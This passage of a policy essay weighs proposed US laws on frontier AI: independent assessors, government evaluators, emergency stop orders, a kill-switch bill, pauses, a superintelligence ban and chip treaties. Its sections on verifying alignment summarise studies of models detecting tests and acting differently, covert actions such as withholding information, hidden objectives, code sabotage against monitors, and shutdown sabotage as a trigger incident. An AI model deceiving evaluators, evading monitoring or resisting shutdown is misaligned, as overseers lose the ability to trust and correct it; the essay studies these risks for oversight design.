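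A better arrangement would follow the Gujarat trial. The Under Secretary would assign an IVO to each developer for a few years and pay it from a common fund. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, and Congress could add the cost of assessment to it. An IVO with 100 people at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. The smallest company in the top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so this would add about 1.5 per cent to its spending.

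### Immunity for the assessor

The July text makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over the catastrophic risks of models it has assessed, even if it overlooked a flaw. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The exception does not cover property damage, even if the IVO lied. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies.

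Without some protection from liability, probably nobody would take the job. Suppose an IVO earns $50 million a year from a developer and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of missing a flaw that causes a $10 trillion disaster. Its expected liability would be $1 billion a year, or 20 times its fee, and no insurer would cover that.

But this argues for a limit on liability, and the bill goes much further. Congress could cap what an IVO pays at, say, five years of fees, and remove the cap if the IVO concealed a problem it knew about. A firm that might lose $250 million would have a strong reason to look carefully. It would also have to be able to pay, through insurance or a bond. (Liability does not guarantee honesty. Andersen could be sued over Enron and approved the accounts anyway.)

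Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The rule is sensible because it rewards assessors for reporting problems in writing. It will mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, though the extra assessments could reveal some failures earlier.

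### Evaluators on the government payroll

The SAFE AI draft would avoid the client problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer could not replace an evaluator it found too strict. Evaluators working on site might also notice things that never reach a formal report, such as a team that keeps postponing a security fix.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors at American reactors since the late 1970s, and normally moves them after seven years at most so they don't become too friendly with the staff. These inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while federal inspectors worked at the site.

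A resident AI evaluator would have a harder job because problems in an AI system are often less visible than rust. Like staff at other regulators, evaluators may also hope for a better-paid job at the company they are checking.

Government evaluators might also be lenient with a company that the president favors. Private assessors have some protection from this, although the Under Secretary could threaten their licences.

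S. 2938, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, contains a partial remedy. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to hand over whatever the program needed, possibly including a model's code, weights and training data. A company that deployed a covered model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would run classified tests with attackers as skilled as real ones. Where feasible, it would also arrange outside assessments and "blind" evaluations, presumably without telling testers whose model they have. Blind testing would make favoritism harder, though an expert might recognize a model from its style.

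The program would give developers a formal report and help Congress design permanent rules. It would end after seven years unless Congress extended it.

### A government evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, like S. 2938, gives the government no power to block a model, and it would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The compulsory evaluations would start once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend precautions, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

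Publication would put some pressure on developers. A hospital or bank might hesitate to buy a model whose developer had rejected CAISI's advice, and a victim's lawyer would quote that advice in court. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, so a developer that waited for CAISI's deadline to pass could lose government customers. But the ban depends only on whether an evaluation took place, so a model with a poor result could still qualify. Bad publicity would also do little to protect people who never chose to use the model.

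The blueprint is stronger on oversight between releases. CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine the most capable developers' internal models, security, monitoring and progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI could give grants to new assessment organisations, which would help if the market were too small to support them. Yearly audits would also check whether developers complied with their safety frameworks.

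OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision for itself. Still, its main argument deserves some weight, because an agency new to the work will make many mistakes, and a mistaken recommendation does less damage than a mistaken ban. This would justify starting with advice and adding a veto for particular tests as CAISI shows they are reliable, but not ruling out a veto.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

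In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over what customers did with their models.

The plan is attractive for misuse that a developer can do little to prevent. If a swindler uses a model to write ordinary business emails, it makes sense for the victims to sue the swindler. A developer could also learn from its certifier what precautions to take, instead of finding out from a court years later. The protection concerns misuse by customers, so it should not excuse a developer whose own agents attack another company during a test.

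But a developer might have been able to stop some kinds of misuse with little effort. Even if it had ignored repeated warnings that swindlers were using its model, the victims would lose their claim against it, and the swindlers may have no money left to pay them. The developers facing the largest lawsuits would also have the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier. The government could withdraw that certifier's authority, but probably only after the harm had become obvious.

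The FRONTIER Act would require assessment without protecting the developer from lawsuits in return. That is the better arrangement for the public, even though the bill protects the assessor too much.

### Can anyone verify alignment?

All of these schemes assume that a competent assessor can tell whether a model is safe. Assessors can often detect dangerous abilities. For example, an agent that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can break into such networks. Alignment is much harder to establish, because an agent that leaves the network alone may be well behaved or may have detected that it is being tested.

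Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model now, and its successors are probably better at this.

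Some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models to think through a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding information. In tests, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also noted more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they believed they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

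Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model in some cases misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the thought that a situation was artificial.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model is aligned if misaligned models can recognize the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is misaligned, that all aligned models pass, and that the test exposes 90 per cent of misaligned models that don't recognize it. If no model recognizes the test, a model that passes has only about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned models recognize the test 80 per cent of the time and then behave well, the chance is about 8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent before testing, so passing shows very little.

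Assessors can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real work or by mixing them into a company's ordinary traffic. This works when testing for minor misconduct, such as faking a test result, but less well for the most important cases, such as seizing a power grid, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to do that.

Auditors can also look inside the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to secretly pursue whatever behavior its scoring programs mistakenly rewarded, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. Three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

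An aim that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. But a similar experiment could make a good licensing exam. The Under Secretary could give each applicant several models, some with planted flaws, and license only the organisations that found most of the flaws.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

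METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its aims. Assessors can test this argument better than most other arguments if the model does not deliberately underperform on the tests. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it will eventually fail.

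METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious because the same methods might have produced a finding of low risk even if the risk was high. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

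An IVO that reached similar conclusions could include them all in its report, and the FRONTIER text would require it to describe any limits on its ability to assess the developer. But the text attaches no consequence to an inconclusive assessment. If the developer can carry on as before, it has little reason to produce better evidence. The Under Secretary could instead require stronger containment and monitoring until the evidence improved.

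Assessors can check those precautions without knowing the model's goals. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research treated a capable model as if it were trying to sabotage its users. They had it write code with hidden flaws, then measured how well a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human review could catch them. An IVO could run the same kind of exercise at a developer. If the company's monitoring caught only half of the planted sabotage, the IVO could report that specific defect, and the company could fix it and repeat the exercise. The result covers only the kinds of sabotage tried in the exercise, so a more inventive model might still evade the monitoring.

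### Access and expertise

Assessors need to see much more than the public does, as the withheld examples from Anthropic show. The FRONTIER text gives IVOs good access, but the public version of their reports could omit trade secrets and details of a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Readers might then think the monitoring is better than it is. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. Compliance auditors are more restricted than IVOs, since a developer may forbid them to take notes or copies.

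Developers can fairly object that every outsider with access to a model's weights is another person thieves could bribe or hack. But an IVO can do most of its work on the company's premises and computers, without taking the weights away. The harder problem is that an IVO can request any record it reasonably needs but, unlike the developer, may not know which records exist.

Employees often do know, and the June draft would have protected those who spoke up. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls its whistleblower section the draft's "best-thought-out provision" because it covered the whole industry and barred companies from making employees sign away their rights. The July bill dropped that section. It lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee for doing so.

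The shortage of experts will be harder to fix. Only three people worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An IVO for each very large developer, resident evaluators for the government and a larger CAISI would all draw on the same small group of people. The FRONTIER text would let IVOs subcontract specialized work while staying responsible for the result. OpenAI's blueprint proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary government posts for researchers from industry. These researchers would bring useful knowledge, but they should not evaluate companies they expect to return to.

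OpenAI also suggests using AI for some of the assessment. This may be unavoidable when a single incident produces as much material as the Hugging Face attack did. An assessor should avoid relying on the developer's own models, because a misaligned model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. Using models from several rival companies would be safer, with people checking a random sample of the same material.

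## Stop orders, pauses and bans

Some proposals would let the government stop AI development, whereas licences, safety plans and audits let it continue under supervision. The narrowest would suspend one dangerous model for a few weeks, and the widest would ban superintelligence permanently.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Secretary could also issue a partial order, such as one that cuts off one group of customers or lets the model run only on computers with no internet connection.

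The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
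3. To continue, the Secretary issues a final order with a written finding and the facts behind it. This lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more and needs a new finding.

If the developer waits until day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary could not gain more time by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

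Every order must state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the danger is no longer imminent, and must respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted. These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had very little chance of challenging the letter that shut down Fable.

But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. If a model is worth $20 billion a year more to its users than older ones, a mistaken 45-day order would cost them about $2.5 billion before any judge considered the evidence. Congress could let a judge review the order within a week or so, and the order could stay in force in the meantime.

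The definition of "imminent" is also ambiguous. The text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could stop any model with a foreseeable and material chance of killing more than 50 people. The section's title refers to emergencies, which supports a narrower reading, but Congress could resolve the ambiguity by requiring that the *harm* be likely within, say, 90 days.

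An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by distilling the model into a new one. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly acted with them, and would not stop an unconnected party that distilled the same model.

The emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to prevent improvised shutdowns, but it might not have prevented the one in June, because the Commerce Department's letter cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get access. A future administration could describe a danger in the same way and keep using export controls.

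### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring |
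| What the order can stop | Training, internal use and release | Running the model and access to it; no mention of training |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Appeal to the government | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, with five days to decide; silence means no |
| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
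| Largest civil penalty for defying the order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The Secretary would have to wait for a listed incident before acting, but some of the listed incidents are warnings that hurt nobody. If a model sabotaged an instruction to shut it down, the Secretary could act at once, without estimating the probability of a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would require an argument that the sabotage could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

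The Kill Switch bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could cover the attack on Hugging Face. Red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The exemption should end as soon as a model affects a computer outside the test.

Shutting down a widely used model could also do harm. If hospitals use it to read scans, an abrupt stop might kill patients. The bill sensibly directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has no equivalent.

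One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argued that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and win more customers, so the bill would act as a "braking system" that lets American AI accelerate. This is plausible for the technical ability to stop a model, which a bank or power company would want its supplier to have, but it does not apply to the government's power to order a stop. The Trump administration would decide when to use that power, as The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out. An order with no end date would give any administration great influence over a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit would be a good addition to the bill.

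### A pause until rules exist

Unlike an emergency order, which stops one model because of evidence about that model, a general pause stops a whole class of models because nobody has good enough evidence about any of them.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched the AI laboratory xAI the same year. No leading laboratory paused training in response.

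*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes commitments from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honor them. Each company decides for itself whether that condition is met, and a company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals. A law solves the second problem within a country because every company there has to stop at once.

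Sanders has proposed two such laws. In March, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers, though companies could keep training models in their existing ones. On 23 September, he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which also contains a pause. The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

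Deciding when to end a pause is harder than starting one:

| Proposal | What would end it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | The passing of at least six months | The date does not depend on whether anything is safer |
| Data center moratorium | A later law that expressly ends it | 41 senators could normally block that law |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A fully staffed department with clear rules | Staffing and rules do not show that anyone can test a model |

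The wording for the data center moratorium comes from the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

The condition in Sanders and Casar's bill is also easy to manipulate. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, or end it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. Meeting the condition would take time even if the president acted in good faith. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and it issued its main mortgage rules about 18 months after that.

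A better condition would measure what the pause is supposed to achieve. For example, Congress could end the pause once independent assessors found at least 90% of the flaws planted in a set of test models. It could also make the pause expire after a year unless it voted for an extension, in case nobody ever passed the test.

AI could still advance during a pause, because companies could keep making training more efficient and use the gains in runs just below the limit of 10^25 operations. Efficiency would probably improve by less than the usual sixfold a year, because companies could not try new methods at full scale. But even a threefold yearly gain would make training nine times as efficient after two years. The first large model after the pause could then be a much bigger advance than usual, and the regulator would have no experience of approving models. Raising the compute limit in small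 steps would reduce this danger.

Delaying AI can also do harm. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposes the bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and that a pause delays them by two years. Two million people would die whom the treatments could have saved. With 8 billion people now alive, the pause would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 4,000.

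The case for a pause depends on whether it would reduce the risk or only postpone it. If researchers learned nothing useful in those two years, two million people would have died without any reduction in the risk. But researchers could learn a good deal, since much of the best work on detecting hidden goals and monitoring agents used models that already existed. A pause on larger models would not have prevented that work.

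### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The ban would be permanent, and its definition changed during September. In the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the text they introduced covers only systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, so it would no longer outlaw AGI as such.

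Most of the bill concerns systems short of superintelligence, which it would subject to a pause and then to strong licensing rules. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. The department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment.

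Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign listed in the bill's summary.

A model that rarely deceives people is still able to deceive them. OpenAI's o3, for example, still took a few covert actions in tests after being trained against them. A strict ban on the ability to deceive would outlaw practically every leading model, including ones on sale today. The same list would be useful as a warning sign, because the department could use it to choose which models to examine more closely.

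People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the company.

The FRONTIER Act would also imprison people for up to ten years, but only if they willfully defied an order or got someone else to defy one. An engineer under the ban might have to work out alone whether a model beat people at "most" tasks, and developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. The department could solve this by examining each plan and forbidding training runs that it thought would produce a banned model, so that only people who went ahead anyway would face prison.

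Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

A public statement from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

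These conditions give researchers a goal, which the Sanders and Casar ban does not. They are also vague. Someone would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would fund optimistic scientists. Congress can repeal any ban it passes, so supporters of superintelligence would have to persuade a future Congress to lift a "permanent" one. Persuading Congress may be a better test of public support than an opinion poll, though Congress is a poor judge of the science.

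### If one country stops

The most influential argument against a pause or a ban is that other countries would carry on. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. A pause would slow the country that adopted it by enough to lose its lead.
3. Rival countries would not pause.
4. It would be worse for a rival to win than for everyone to run the extra risks of racing.
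5. So no country should pause alone.

President Trump accepts at least the first premise. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot". He also opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks a related argument, that countries should give up safety rules in order to win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies to three of its assumptions:

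- **A lead will last.** Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Giving up safety for an advantage that disappears within months is a bad trade.
- **Regulation is a serious drag.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Abiri gives the example of environmental standards for cars, which encouraged the growth of Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
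- **Winning the race makes a country safer.** Without safeguards, the same technology gives enemies better tools for propaganda and may put biological weapons within reach of small groups. In the long run, racing countries may deploy AGI that they cannot control.

The first reply is much less reassuring for supporters of a pause, because a rival that can close most of a gap in 13 months can probably overtake a country that stops for two years. A rival that advances mainly by copying the leader would slow down too, but it would be risky to count on that. The second reply works for audits and incident reports but not for a pause, which is meant to stop the work.

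The third is the important one, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is also a disaster for the country that builds it. To illustrate how much depends on this danger, suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster scores −100 for both countries. If there is no disaster, a country scores 20 if it builds superintelligence alone, −20 if only its rival builds it, and 0 if they tie. The table gives Country A's expected score.

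| Chance of disaster if one country races / if both do | A races, B stops | Both stop | Both race | A stops, B races | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 8 | 0 | −15 | −28 | Race, whatever B does |
| 20% / 30% | −4 | 0 | −30 | −36 | Do the same as B |
| 40% / 70% | −28 | 0 | −70 | −52 | Stop, whatever B does |

At the lowest risk, both countries race and score −15, although both would do better by stopping. To stop, they would need an agreement with penalties, because each would gain by cheating. At the middle level, neither wants to race alone, so each needs only reliable evidence that the other has stopped. At the highest level, a country should stop even if its rival doesn't. Much of the argument about competition is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

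The objection is also much weaker against narrow powers. An 18-day suspension of one model would take away almost none of a country's lead, while a two-year pause could eliminate it. A regulator can also exempt defensive work from a suspension. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to regulate, but it does not address the objection about China.

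### Inspections and mutual limits

An obvious precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology.

Belfield proposes an equivalent for AI chips, the Secure Chips Agreement, to support an international agency. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry. Inspectors would track chips from sale to sale and make random checks, and manufacturers might later build monitoring features into the chips. The agency would also help member countries share the benefits of AI.

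Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each sensitive item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Belfield estimates that such a run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

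A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in 116 days. They would fit in one large room and use perhaps 1.5 megawatts. A treaty that limited only the very largest runs could rely heavily on satellites and electricity records, but one that used the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would need to account for small groups of chips, including those sold before the registry existed.

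China might also reject a system based on American export controls, which already restrict its access to chips. An AI treaty that let American companies keep training while others stopped would look as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

A closer model for the two leading countries is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. Both sides destroyed those missiles and let the other's inspectors watch. Although neither trusted the other, the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Data centers are harder to inspect than missile bases, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to learn something about how the chips are being used, and companies on both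 sides would worry that this would expose their secrets.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced limits on developing AI.

Xi was in Washington for a state visit the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". As of 23 September, the two governments had no such agreement. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek one, but both departments would answer to the president.
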